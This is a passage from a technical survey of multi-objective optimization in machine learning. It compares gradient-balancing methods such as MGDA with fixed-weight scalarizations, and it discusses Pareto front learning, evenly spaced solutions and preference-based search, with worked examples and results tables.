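*Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (Chen, Fernando and colleagues, 2024) presents MoDo, which adjusts the weights a little at each step using products of gradients from two independent mini-batches. Using two batches avoids bias. For example, if the true slope is 1 and each estimate is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the square of one estimate averages 2, but the product of two independent estimates averages 1, which is the square of the true slope. A separate step size controls how fast the weights change. If it is zero, the weights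 stay fixed, and if it is large, MoDo behaves like MGDA.

*Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* identifies when gradient noise changes MGDA's direction the most. In general, an error of size $\delta$ in the gradients can change the direction by an amount of order $\sqrt\delta$, so an error of 0.0001 can cause a change of around 0.01. If the gradients are clearly different, the change is only proportional to $\delta$. The paper's method, MoRe, therefore uses MGDA when the gradients differ enough and switches to fixed weights when they nearly coincide.

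MoRe's squared stationarity gap shrinks at a rate of about $1/T$, compared with $T^{-1/4}$ in the earlier analysis of Liu and Vicente's method. But the bound does not depend on the switching threshold, so it would hold even if MoRe used fixed weights at every step, which weakens the case for balancing. The growing batch size weakens it too, because $T$ steps use on the order of $T^2$ examples, making the rate per example about the same as for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The paper also lists a later version of MoCo with a rate of $T^{-2/3}$ at a constant batch size, which is faster per example.

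#### Optimization, generalization and conflict avoidance

Removing the bias may not improve the final model. Chen and colleagues split the stationarity gap on new data into the gap on the training data and the difference between the two gaps. More training steps shrink the first part but can increase the second, because the model comes to depend more on the particular training examples. They also measure how closely the update follows MGDA's direction. Following it closely requires the weights to adapt faster than the parameters, which weakens the guarantee for the training gap.

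With $n$ training examples and non-convex losses, the bound on the gap for new data shrinks as $n^{-1/6}$ under the best settings. If the updates must also approach MGDA's direction, it shrinks only as $n^{-1/10}$. Halving the first bound takes 64 times as much data, and halving the second takes 1,024 times as much. For losses that curve upward in every direction, the rates are $n^{-1/2}$ and $n^{-1/6}$. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that avoiding conflict hurts any particular network.

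An experiment in the MoRe paper is consistent with this. On image classification across four visual styles, a deterministic version of MGDA had lower average test accuracy than Liu and Vicente's stochastic version on every style. The difference was 6.7 percentage points for art and less than 1 point for each of the other styles.

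## Fixed weights: which solutions they reach and how they compare in practice

The older alternative to balancing gradients is to fix weights $\lambda_i$ before training and minimize $\sum_i\lambda_i f_i$ with an ordinary optimizer. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues call the case where every weight is 1 *unitary scalarization* (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022). It needs only one backward pass per step, however many tasks there are.

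### What a weighted sum guarantees

If every weight is positive, any global minimum of the weighted sum is Pareto optimal. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* with an argument familiar from the convex case. A parameter setting that dominated the minimum would have a lower weighted sum, which is impossible.

The step itself doesn't use convexity, so it applies to neural networks too. But it concerns global minima, which training may not find. It also requires every weight to be positive. With all the weight on task 1, for example, networks A and E from the first table tie, although A dominates E.

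For convex objectives, the converse nearly holds. Every Pareto optimal $\theta^*$ minimizes some weighted sum, though some of the weights may be zero. The proof compares two sets of loss vectors:

- The first set contains every vector $u$ that some setting matches or beats, meaning that $f_i(\theta)\le u_i$ for every $i$. It is convex because the objectives are convex.
- The second set contains every vector that is strictly below $f(\theta^*)$ in all coordinates. It is convex too.

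The sets do not overlap, because a shared vector would mean some setting is strictly better than $\theta^*$ on every objective. So a line (for two objectives), a plane (for three) or its higher-dimensional equivalent separates them. The direction perpendicular to it gives the weights, none of which is negative, because the first set extends upward without limit. Since $f(\theta^*)$ lies on the boundary between the two sets, no setting has a lower weighted sum.

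For the parabolas $x^2$ and $(x-2)^2$, positive weights reach every Pareto optimal point except 0 and 2, which require a weight of zero.

### Bounded trade-offs

Geoffrion's proper Pareto optimality excludes those two endpoints, because a small rise in one loss there can bring an unboundedly larger fall in the other. Formally, a Pareto optimal $\theta^*$ is *proper* if there is a finite number $M$ such that, whenever another setting $\theta$ improves an objective $i$, it worsens some objective $j$ with

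$$f_i(\theta^*)-f_i(\theta)\ \le\ M\,\big(f_j(\theta)-f_j(\theta^*)\big).$$

Minimizing a sum with positive weights always gives a proper solution. For two objectives, suppose a move away from the minimum lowers $f_2$ and raises $f_1$. The weighted sum can't fall, so $\lambda_2$ times the decrease is at most $\lambda_1$ times the increase. The ratio of the decrease to the increase is therefore at most $M=\lambda_1/\lambda_2$ for such moves. With $m$ objectives, $M$ can be $m-1$ times the largest ratio between two weights.

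At $x=0.5$ the weights are $3/4$ and $1/4$, so a move can lower $f_2$ by at most 3 units for each unit it raises $f_1$. Geoffrion also proved the converse for convex objectives, that every proper solution minimizes a weighted sum with all weights positive.

### A front that weighted sums miss

Without convexity, weighted sums can miss almost the whole front. Let $s$ run from 0 to $\pi/2$, with losses

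$$f_1=\cos s,\qquad f_2=\sin s.$$

Raising $s$ lowers $f_1$ and raises $f_2$, so every $s$ is Pareto optimal. The front is a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1) that bulges away from the ideal point (0, 0).

With weight $w$ on $f_1$, the weighted sum is $w\cos s+(1-w)\sin s$. The sum is positive between the endpoints and its second derivative is minus the sum, so it has no minimum there. It equals $w$ at $s=0$ and $1-w$ at $s=\pi/2$. Minimizing it therefore gives (1, 0) when $w<0.5$, (0, 1) when $w>0.5$, and either point when $w=0.5$.

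The midpoint $s=\pi/4$, with losses of about (0.71, 0.71), is Pareto optimal and Pareto stationary with equal weights. But along the front, the equal-weight sum is largest at this point, 0.71 compared with 0.5 at either end, so gradient descent on that sum moves away from the midpoint unless it starts exactly there.

The midpoint is also proper. The best trade from there is to move to an endpoint, which lowers one loss by about 0.71 and raises the other by about 0.29, so $M=1+\sqrt2\approx 2.41$ is enough. Geoffrion's converse therefore fails without convexity.

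### Minimizing the largest weighted loss

*Tchebycheff scalarization* replaces the sum with a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_i\ \lambda_i\big(f_i(\theta)-z_i\big),$$

where $z$ is the ideal point or a point slightly below it. With equal weights, this is the worst-loss rule. On the quarter circle with $z=(0,0)$, equal weights minimize the larger of $\cos s$ and $\sin s$, which selects the midpoint. A weight of $\lambda$ on $f_1$ selects the point where $\lambda\cos s=(1-\lambda)\sin s$, so varying $\lambda$ moves the solution smoothly along the entire front.

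This works for a front of any shape. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, give the classical theorem that a solution is weakly Pareto optimal if and only if it minimizes this maximum for some weights. For a weakly Pareto optimal $\theta^*$, suitable weights are $\lambda_i$ proportional to $1/(f_i(\theta^*)-z_i)$, with $z$ strictly below the ideal point. These weights make all the terms equal at $\theta^*$, so a setting with a smaller maximum would make every term smaller. It would then be strictly better than $\theta^*$ on every objective, which weak Pareto optimality rules out.

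As with the worst-loss rule, ties are possible: with $z=(0,0)$ and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, networks A and E both score 0.9.

The maximum also has a kink wherever its largest terms tie, and that is usually where the solution is. For convex objectives, the standard method for such functions needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps to get within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, compared with $1/\epsilon$ for a smooth function. Lin and colleagues therefore minimize

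$$\mu\log\sum_i e^{\lambda_i(f_i-z_i)/\mu},$$

which exceeds the true maximum by at most $\mu\log m$. On a convex front, the smooth version can reach every Pareto optimal solution for any $\mu>0$. On other fronts $\mu$ has to be small enough. For the quarter circle with weights of one half each, it selects the midpoint when $\mu=0.1$ but an endpoint when $\mu=0.5$. For neural networks, the guarantee is again only that a point where the gradient of this function is zero is Pareto stationary.

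### Weights are not measures of importance

People often read a weight of 0.6 as "60% of the importance". The table shows what different weights do in the two examples.

| Weight on $f_1$ | Parabolas, weighted sum | Quarter circle, weighted sum | Quarter circle, Tchebycheff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (3.24, 0.04) | (1, 0) | (0.99, 0.11) |
| 0.4 | (1.44, 0.64) | (1, 0) | (0.83, 0.55) |
| 0.5 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
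| 0.6 | (0.64, 1.44) | (0, 1) | (0.55, 0.83) |
| 0.9 | (0.04, 3.24) | (0, 1) | (0.11, 0.99) |

A weight of 0.6 on $f_1$ gives a moderate compromise in one column and gives $f_1$ complete priority in another. Even on a smooth convex front, where the weights act as an exchange rate between the losses, the solution's distance from the middle depends on the front's shape.

The weights also have to correct for the sizes of the losses. Xin and colleagues trained networks on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, to label the parts of each image and estimate depth. The labelling loss was about ten times as large as the depth loss. Most of the models on the Pareto front for test losses were trained with a labelling weight below 0.2. A low weight can offset a larger loss, so it doesn't mean that labelling was considered less important.

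### Three tasks in a narrow network

The quarter circle is artificial, so it doesn't show whether real models have such fronts. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) answer this question for networks with two linear layers in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*. A shared layer computes $q$ numbers from each input, and each of the $k$ tasks predicts its own target from a weighted sum of those numbers, with squared error as the loss. If $q\ge k$, every task can reach its own best loss at the same time, but if $q<k$, changing the shared layer to lower one task's loss can raise another's.

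Take three tasks, three training examples and $q=1$, and suppose the shared number can take any value on each example. Let the tasks' targets on the three examples be

$$y_1=(2,0,1),\qquad y_2=(-1,-\sqrt3,1),\qquad y_3=(-1,\sqrt3,1).$$

The shared layer produces one number for each of the three examples, and each task can only rescale these numbers. Only the direction of the vector they form therefore matters, so let $s$ be the unit vector in that direction. After the best rescaling, the loss on task $i$ is $\|y_i\|^2-(y_i\cdot s)^2$, which here is $5-(y_i\cdot s)^2$.

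| Shared output $s$ | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0,0)$ | (1, 4, 4) | 9 |
| $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}2,0)$ | (4, 1, 4) | 9 |
| $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2,0)$ | (4, 4, 1) | 9 |
| $(-2,0,1)/\sqrt5$ | (3.2, 3.2, 3.2) | 9.6 |

No weighted sum selects the balanced solution in the last row. If the weights add up to 1, its weighted loss is always 3.2. The weighted losses of the other three solutions average 3, so at least one of them is 3 or less.

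The balanced solution is still Pareto optimal. Let $p_i=y_i\cdot s$. Every $s$ of length 1 satisfies $3\sum_i p_i^2+(\sum_i p_i)^2=18$. Increasing any $|p_i|$ from its balanced value without decreasing another would push the left side above 18, so no $s$ improves one task without hurting another.

#### Why the front has creases

The products $p_i$ trace out an ellipsoid as $s$ varies, but the losses depend only on their squares. Dropping the signs folds the ellipsoid into $2^{k-1}$ surfaces (four for three tasks). Where two surfaces meet, they can form a crease. A weighted sum can select a point in a crease only if its weight vector is perpendicular to both surfaces there, which is impossible if they slope differently. Hu and colleagues call this *gradient disagreement*.

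They prove when the problem disappears in two cases:

- For $q=1$, weighted sums reach the whole front if it is possible to reverse the signs of some of the tasks' best predictions so that no two of them have a negative dot product. Reversing a sign is harmless because a task can multiply the shared number by a negative value.
- For $q=k-1$, the corresponding condition is that some choice of signs leaves no negative entries in the inverse of the matrix of dot products.

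These conditions are also necessary, under two technical assumptions about the front that aren't needed for three tasks. In the example, every pair of targets has a dot product of −1. Reversing one target changes two of these dot products to 1 but leaves the third at −1, so the first condition fails. The second condition holds, so weighted sums would reach the whole front with $q=2$.

If the best predictions are drawn at random from a symmetric distribution, the probability that the first condition holds shrinks exponentially with the number of tasks. Hu and colleagues do not cover non-linear networks or values of $q$ strictly between 1 and $k-1$.

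Their picture of a crease wrongly marks the point where three surfaces meet as a balanced Pareto optimum. The picture uses the vectors $(0.98,0,0.2)$, $(-0.49,-0.85,0.2)$ and $(-0.49,0.85,0.2)$. At the marked point, $(y_i\cdot s)^2$ is about 0.22 for every task, but $s=(1,0,0)$ gives 0.96, 0.24 and 0.24, so it dominates that point. The theorems do not depend on the picture.

#### The robot-arm experiment

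Hu and colleagues tested the theory on SARCOS, a dataset for predicting the torques that move a robot arm. They chose three of its seven torques, for which the first condition fails, and used $q=1$ with 40,000 training examples. They drew 100,000 sets of weights at random and computed the best network for each exactly, without training. The solutions clustered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, where one or two tasks do well at the expense of the rest. None were in a large central region of the front, but MGDA and its faster approximation both found solutions there.

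The evidence for the gap is strong because the minima are exact and the weights are densely sampled, but the evidence for MGDA is weaker. Hu and colleagues ran it to convergence "to guarantee" Pareto optimality, but convergence guarantees only stationarity. They also ran each method from 300 random starts and omitted from the plot any run with an error above 1 on at least one task. This removed 102 of the MGDA runs and 60 of the runs with the approximation. The data were standardized, so an error of 1 is no better than always predicting the average.

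#### Two ways to remove the gap

One remedy is to choose at random among several networks for each prediction, which makes the front convex, as lotteries do in Nash's bargaining problem. Weighted sums can then reach all of it. In the three-task example, choosing among the first three solutions with equal probability gives expected losses of (3, 3, 3), which dominate the balanced solution's (3.2, 3.2, 3.2). Hu and colleagues confirmed on SARCOS that such mixtures fill the empty region and dominate the solutions MGDA found. However, each prediction still comes from a single network that favors some tasks over others.

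The other remedy is a larger network. Hu and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer of $nk$ ReLU units can fit $n$ training examples on all $k$ tasks with zero error. The Pareto front of the training losses is then a single point that minimizes every positive weighting, although the losses on new data can still conflict.

### What happens in trained networks

#### Tuned weights and balancing methods on the same front

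Xin and colleagues trained small translation models from English into two languages at once. They kept the models small to make the tasks compete. For French (41 million training examples) and Chinese (26 million), they set the weights by varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. Nine shares and six learning rates gave 54 models for each front. They then used the same batch size and number of steps to train models with MGDA, PCGrad and three other methods that adjust the weights during training.

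Each of those methods produced a point on the front that the fixed weights had already traced. In most runs the adjusted weights barely changed during training, so the methods behaved much like fixed weights. The results for French and German were similar.

Pairing French with Romanian, which had only 0.6 million examples, still produced a clear front on the training data. On test data there was no trade-off, because weights near 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best result for both languages. The balancing methods ended near equal weights and did significantly worse.

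On Cityscapes, the fixed-weight models again formed the front, and the balancing methods fell well short of it. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 attributes to predict, average test error was 9.23% for fixed weights, 9.35% for PCGrad and 9.53% for MGDA. Earlier papers reported anything from 8.25% to 10.82% for MGDA alone. Xin and colleagues suspect that the baselines were poorly tuned. In their translation experiments, a coarse grid of learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed.

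Computing separate gradients also takes time. MGDA cut the translation model's training speed from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. A model four times as deep, trained with fixed weights, ran at 5.5 steps per second and improved the whole front.

#### Equal weights with regularization

Kurin and colleagues go further and argue that equal weights are usually enough. They argue that balancing methods help mainly by reducing overfitting, which standard regularization such as dropout, weight penalties and early stopping can do with less computation. On the two-digit problem, with ten runs per method, the confidence intervals for test accuracy overlapped. No balancing method consistently beat equal weights across their image and reinforcement-learning benchmarks.

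They also chose models using validation data and reported results on separate test data. Several earlier papers had reported validation results, which favour methods that overfit to the validation data.

The two critiques disagree about the reason. Xin and colleagues find that balancing methods mostly reach a different point on the same front than equal weights do, and that the choice of weights matters a lot on Cityscapes. Their Romanian result is also evidence against the regularization explanation, since the balancing methods overfitted there while well-chosen weights did not.

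#### Harder problems

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, suspected that the critics' test problems were too easy. When two tasks are alike, their gradients have similar lengths, so several balancing methods give them equal weight. When a network classified two digits, nearly all the balancing methods ended with weights near 0.5 and did no better than equal weights.

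They then made the tasks less alike. In one version, the network classifies the left digit and reconstructs the image of the right one. They also added a third task and more object classes to Cityscapes, and tested a problem with 11 molecular properties. Equal weights now did clearly worse than the alternatives.

To test other fixed weights, they retrained with the weights held constant at the values a balancing method had reached. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) instead tried 20 sets of fixed weights on each of three image problems and compared the best set with ten other methods. The table gives the mean percentage change in performance relative to training a separate network for each task, with higher values being better.

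| Study | Problem | Equal weights | Other fixed weights | Best balancing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gama and Grassi | classify one digit, reconstruct the other | −8.95 | −3.25 | −2.14 |
| Gama and Grassi | street scenes, 3 tasks | −5.31 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Gama and Grassi | molecules, 11 tasks | −135.7 | −53.66 | −53.62 |
| Yang and colleagues | driving data, 2 tasks | −1.14 | 0.44 | −0.63 |
| Yang and colleagues | street scenes, 3 tasks | −10.62 | 1.42 | 0.92 |
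| Yang and colleagues | indoor scenes, 3 tasks | −0.97 | 6.73 | 6.35 |

In every row, equal weights do worst, and good fixed weights come close to the best balancing method or beat it. The small differences between the last two columns are not very reliable, because Gama and Grassi trained each of their final street-scene and molecule models only about three times, and picking the best of 20 weightings favours lucky runs. The molecule results with fixed weights also varied widely. Weights from the balancing run with the best learning rate gave results between about −50% and −95%, and the −53.66 in the table comes from a run with a different learning rate.

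The averages hide trade-offs too. On the digit problem, the best balancing method, CAGrad, lost 1.7% on classification and 2.6% on reconstruction compared with separate networks, while equal weights lost 1.0% and 16.9%. Most people would prefer CAGrad's result, but it doesn't dominate the equal-weights result, which was better on classification.

Smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, which also uses fixed weights, has had mixed results. In Lin and colleagues' test on the indoor scenes, it improved on separate networks by 8.5% with equal weights, compared with 7.7% for Nash-MTL and 0.9% for an equal-weight sum. Yang and colleagues measured an improvement of only 0.3% on the same dataset.

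#### A 2026 comparison

*Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning* compares fixed weights with balancing methods when a single task has several losses. A version of MGDA that normalizes the gradients lowered a standard measure of an image model's reconstruction error from 79.0 to 46.6. In a molecule-design problem, treating three rewards separately raised the share of molecules that met all three criteria from 23.5% to 54.1%. UPGrad, another balancing method, improved an image model with five objectives but made one with three objectives worse. The balancing methods increased running time by 2% to 64%.

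In the classification experiments, most of the improvement came from giving each class its own loss and adding these losses with fixed, balanced weights, not from balancing gradients. The ordinary average loss is also a weighted sum of the class losses, but it weights each class by its share of the images, so rare classes get little weight.

### Ranking the methods takes a preference

If each method produces a different point on the same Pareto front, none dominates another, and their ranking depends on how the evaluator weights the tasks. Choosing the best method then requires trading off the tasks, which is the problem the methods are meant to solve.

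Xin and colleagues show this for the French and Chinese models. MGDA ranks above PCGrad and GradNorm (which evens out the lengths of the gradients) when French has a weight of 0.9, but below both when the weights are equal. At every weighting, the best fixed sampling rate does at least as well as all three.

Averaging over tasks hides the same choice. On the molecules, Nash-MTL has the best mean change, −53.6%, compared with −56.9% for FAMO, which needs less computation because it adjusts weights using only the loss values. FAMO has the better median, −17.0% compared with −21.4% for Nash-MTL. The mean depends heavily on the worst properties, some of which are several times worse than with a separate network.

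On the indoor scenes, Yang and colleagues' best fixed weights narrowly beat the balancing method FairGrad on mean change. But FairGrad has the smaller total drop in performance, ignoring tasks that improved, at 1.0% compared with 3.3% for the fixed weights. Someone replacing separate networks already in use might well care more about the total drop.

### What it takes to find the weights

The case for tuned weights depends on having enough compute to tune them. Xin and colleagues call their own grid search "computationally prohibitive" for general use. One training run on the driving data takes 156 hours, so trying 20 weightings takes more than 3,000 hours. Gama and Grassi avoided a search only by running a balancing method first.

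Yang and colleagues looked for signs during training that the weights are good. In 19 runs on street scenes, the better weightings made the tasks' weighted gradients similar in length and their weighted losses similar in size. Their method, AutoScale, estimates weights with such properties during the first fifth of training and then keeps them fixed. In a single run, its best version improved on separate networks by 5.9% on the indoor scenes, compared with 6.7% for the 20-trial search.

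This means fixed weights take less effort to use, but it builds in a preference. The score used to judge the weightings counts every task equally, so the best ones unsurprisingly give the tasks similar influence. A user who cares mainly about one task would need different weights.

### Why the theory and the experiments seem to disagree

Xin and colleagues asked whether networks trained with weighted sums fail to reach the Pareto front. Hu and colleagues answer "a definitive 'Yes'" for linear networks, but in the translation experiments no balancing method found a solution beyond the front obtained by varying the weights. Several differences between the studies explain most of this discrepancy.

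The simplest difference between the theory and the experiments is the number of tasks. With two tasks and $q=1$, reversing one sign always removes a negative dot product, so Hu and colleagues' condition holds and weighted sums reach the whole front. Their theory predicts a failure only with three or more tasks. Xin and colleagues used two tasks in each of their translation and Cityscapes experiments, and on CelebA they compared only averages over the 40 attributes.

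The failures occur when the shared layer is narrower than the number of tasks, which is rare in practice. Gama and Grassi suggest that fixed weights work in their experiments because deep networks have large capacity. This can't be the full explanation, since the translation models had a clear trade-off on the training data, so their front was not a single point. Weighted sums need only a front that bows toward the ideal point. The translation fronts seemed to have this shape, as intermediate weights gave intermediate results.

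The theorems also concern exact global minima, but training in the experiments may stop elsewhere. If the front has two convex stretches with a bulge between them, a run can settle at a local minimum of the weighted sum that is not a global minimum under any weights. Fixed-weight training may therefore reach solutions that the theory rules out and miss some that it predicts.

The two results are about different questions. Hu and colleagues show that some Pareto optimal solutions can't be reached with any choice of weights. This doesn't mean that a balancing method will find those solutions or that a given user would want them. Xin and colleagues show that the solutions existing balancing methods find are no better than those found with fixed weights. Hu and colleagues accept that finding but point out that Xin and colleagues' theorem covers only convex losses. It therefore doesn't explain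 why fixed weights do so well in deep networks, and no one has yet proved a theorem that does.

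## Stating preferences before, during or after the search

Researchers disagree about when the user should state a preference. *A posteriori* methods compute many Pareto optimal solutions and let the user pick one. *A priori* methods ask for the preference first and compute a single solution that fits it. *Interactive* methods show the user a few solutions, use the user's reaction to guide the next search, and repeat.

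The argument for stating preferences after the search is that people can't judge a trade-off before they know the options. Someone might insist on a perfectly fair classifier without knowing that a slightly less fair one would be far more accurate. Celik and colleagues argue that reducing the problem to a single trade-off in advance withholds information from decision makers, which matters most in areas such as criminal justice and credit scoring.

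The argument against finding the whole Pareto set before choosing a solution is that most of the work is wasted. The set usually contains infinitely many solutions, but the user deploys only one. *Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent* calls giving users the entire set "both intractable and unnecessary". *Optimization on Pareto sets* (Roy, So and Ma, 2023) adds that even a representative sample becomes too large as the number of objectives and parameters grows.

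### After the search: one network for every preference

*Pareto front learning* trains one network that takes a preference vector as an extra input, instead of training a separate model for each of many weightings. A user can then change the vector after training and get different predictions.

MOSEL, the method of Celik and colleagues, does this in a single training run. It splits the network into two parts. The representation network processes the input and never receives the preference vector. The preference network takes the resulting features together with the vector and makes the prediction. In the image classifier ResNet-34, the split comes after the third of four groups of layers, where a small added layer converts the preference vector into a scaling factor and a shift for each feature channel. Each training step then works as follows:

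1. Draw a preference vector at random, with non-negative entries that add up to 1.
2. Run a batch of examples through both parts of the network, using this vector.
3. Combine the losses into one number, with the vector as the weights of a weighted sum or of a smooth Tchebycheff function.
4. Compute the gradient of that number once and update both parts, with a smaller learning rate for the preference network.

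The unequal learning rates come from the theory of *Stackelberg games*, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds as well as possible. Here the preference network is the leader and the representation network is the follower. The follower learns faster, which is meant to keep it close to its best response.

#### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose both parts of the network minimize the combined loss for some preference vector. The gradient of the combined loss with respect to all the parameters is then zero. By the chain rule, this gradient is a sum of the objectives' gradients with positive coefficients, and dividing by the coefficients' total gives a weighted average that is also zero. So the network is Pareto stationary for that vector, but the theorem does not show that it is Pareto optimal.

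It also assumes that one representation network is a best response to every preference vector at once, and such a network may not exist. Take two parameters, $p$ in the representation network and $q$ in the preference network, and the objectives

$$f_1=p^2+q^2,\qquad f_2=(p-2)^2+(q-2)^2.$$

With weight $w$ on $f_1$, the best value of both parameters is $2(1-w)$. The preference network can adjust $q$ to each weight, but $p$ must be the same for all weights. If training draws $w$ evenly between 0 and 1, $p$ settles near 1, the best value on average. A user who asks for $w=0.8$ then gets $p=1$ and $q=0.4$, with losses (1.16, 3.56). Setting both parameters to 0.7 would give (0.98, 3.38), which is better on both objectives. The user's solution is not even Pareto stationary. A large network may learn features that serve every preference well, but the theorem does not show that it will.

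#### What the experiments found

Celik and colleagues tested MOSEL on four fairness problems. The objectives were classification loss and a smooth measure of the gap between two groups' true positive rates. They queried each trained network with 25 evenly spaced preference vectors. They compared MOSEL with COSMOS, an earlier single-run method, and with a simple alternative that trains an ordinary classifier and then adjusts its decision thresholds for each group.

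They scored the results by *relative hypervolume*, which measures what share of the area between the ideal and nadir points the solutions dominate. The table gives this score on test data for the weighted-sum version of MOSEL. The last column gives the average number of that version's 25 solutions that none of the others dominated on the training losses.

| Dataset | MOSEL | COSMOS | Adjusted thresholds | Undominated MOSEL solutions |
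|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.849 | 0.830 | 0.618 | 22.8 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.568 | 0.567 | 0.645 | 15.6 |
| Default (credit) | 0.922 | 0.905 | 0.925 | 17.0 |
| FairFace (photographs) | 0.701 | 0.176 | 0.708 | 13.6 |

MOSEL is far ahead of COSMOS on FairFace but only slightly ahead on the other datasets. Adjusted thresholds do as well or better on three of the four datasets, though the Tchebycheff version of MOSEL beats them on FairFace with 0.734. The last column shows the theorem's limits in practice. On FairFace, about 11 of the 25 preference vectors gave a model that was no better on either training loss than some other setting of the same network, and worse on at least one.

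The savings in computation are clearer. On the CelebA photographs, MOSEL added 672 parameters to a network of 17.5 million and took as long to train as an equal-weight sum. MGDA took three times as long and produced only one solution. PCGrad, retrained for each of five preferences, took almost ten times as long.

Someone still has to set the preference vector before using the model. To report results with many attributes at once, Celik and colleagues took the solution closest to zero loss, which is one of the no-preference rules. They note that attributes with high losses contribute the most to that distance. They call choosing a preference vector an open problem that becomes harder as objectives are added.

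### Why evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced solutions

A user who will choose from a handful of models needs them to be spread along the front. The usual approach is to space the weights evenly, but this rarely spaces the solutions evenly. On the lopsided front $f_1=t$, $f_2=(1-t)^2$, a weight of $w$ on $f_1$ selects

$$t=1-\frac{w}{2(1-w)}$$

as long as $w$ is at most $2/3$. Every larger weight selects $t=0$, so a third of the possible weights give the same solution. The table compares five evenly spaced weights with five that place the solutions at equal distances along the curve.

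| Evenly spaced weight | Losses | Corrected weight | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 0) |
| 0.25 | (0.83, 0.03) | 0.408 | (0.66, 0.12) |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.550 | (0.39, 0.37) |
| 0.75 | (0, 1) | 0.622 | (0.18, 0.68) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 0.667 | (0, 1) |

With the evenly spaced weights, one of the five training runs produces a duplicate solution, and none of the runs reaches most of the upper half of the front.

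*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) explains the mismatch by tracking how a point moves along the front as the weight $w$ changes. The point's speed is the length of the derivative of the loss vector with respect to $w$. Integrating the speed from 0 to $w$ gives the distance covered, and dividing by the total length gives $\Phi(w)$, the fraction of the front covered. To get evenly spaced solutions, we choose the weights at which $\Phi$ equals $0, 1/N, 2/N, \ldots, 1$.

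Nobody knows $\Phi$ before training, so SURF estimates it in rounds:

1. Start with evenly spaced weights and train each model for a limited number of steps.
2. Measure the straight-line distances between neighbouring loss vectors and add them up to estimate $\Phi$ at each weight.
3. Fit a smooth increasing curve through these estimates and blend it with the previous estimate, so that noise in one round does not move the weights too far.
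4. Read off new weights from the curve and continue training each model from where it stopped.

For two objectives, Jiang and colleagues prove that the error in $\Phi$ shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor of order $1/N^2$. The proof assumes that a change of variables makes the objectives strongly convex and that every change of weight moves the solution. The lopsided front violates the second assumption for weights above $2/3$.

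In one standard test, a submarine must balance the value of a treasure against travel time. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring solutions was 17 times as wide as the smallest. SURF reduced this ratio to 1.45 and roughly doubled the area the solutions dominated. In another test, where time is divided between fishing and collecting wood, SURF reduced the ratio from 1.75 to 1.12 but did not increase the dominated area.

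Where evenly spaced solutions fall on the front depends on the units of the losses. If we multiply $f_2$ by 4 on the lopsided front, the solution halfway along the curve moves from $t=0.389$ to $t=0.307$. So the solutions a user chooses from already reflect a judgment about how to compare the losses. A later method (Jiang, Sattigeri and Chen, 2026, *SURFACE*) lets the user make this judgment explicit by requesting more solutions in some regions than in others. It also covers fronts with more than two objectives.

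### Before the search: aiming along a ray

If the user can say how large the losses should be relative to each other, one solution is enough. Mahapatra and Rajan (2021), in *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning*, ask for a vector $r$ of positive priorities and look for a Pareto optimal solution with

$$r_1f_1=r_2f_2=\dots=r_mf_m.$$

The losses that satisfy these equations form a ray from the origin, and the method searches for the point where the ray meets the front. For the parabolas $x^2$ and $(x-2)^2$ with $r=(4,1)$, the second loss must be four times the first. That happens at $x=2/3$, where the losses are about (0.44, 1.78).

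Common descent directions can't always reach this point. At $x=1.5$ the losses are (2.25, 0.25), so the second loss must rise to get to $x=2/3$. Mahapatra and Rajan's algorithm therefore alternates between two modes. *Balance mode* finds the combination of gradients that comes closest to removing the part of the loss vector perpendicular to the ray. At $x=1.5$ this part is about (2.06, −0.51), so the algorithm moves left to lower the first loss and raise the second. Once the losses are close to the ray, *descent mode* aims to lower each loss in proportion to its size, which moves the loss vector along the ray toward the origin. Each step requires solving a small optimization problem with one unknown per objective.

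Mahapatra and Rajan prove convergence from random starting points under regularity assumptions, but they define the target using local Pareto optimality. The ray can also miss the front. If we add 1 to each parabola, both losses lie between 1 and 5 on the Pareto set, so neither can be less than a fifth of the other. No point on the front then has a ratio of 1 to 10, and a user would need to know the ends of the front to avoid asking for one.

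### Minimizing a preference function over the Pareto set

A more general approach is to supply a *preference function* $f_0$ and find the Pareto optimal solution that minimizes it. This function can depend on anything about the model, such as its loss on a general dataset or the welfare of all its users. If $f_0=(x-3)^2$ in the parabola example, its minimum at $x=3$ is outside the Pareto set, so the chosen solution is $x=2$, where $f_0$ is smallest within the set.

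This problem is NP-hard even when the preference function is linear, partly because the Pareto set can be curved and have sharp corners. Roy and colleagues avoid this shape by optimizing over the weights instead. If every objective is strongly convex, the weighted sum for each weight vector $\lambda$ has exactly one minimizer $x^*(\lambda)$, and these minimizers make up the whole Pareto set. Minimizing $f_0$ over the Pareto set is therefore the same as minimizing $f_0(x^*(\lambda))$ over the weights, which form a segment for two objectives and a triangle for three.

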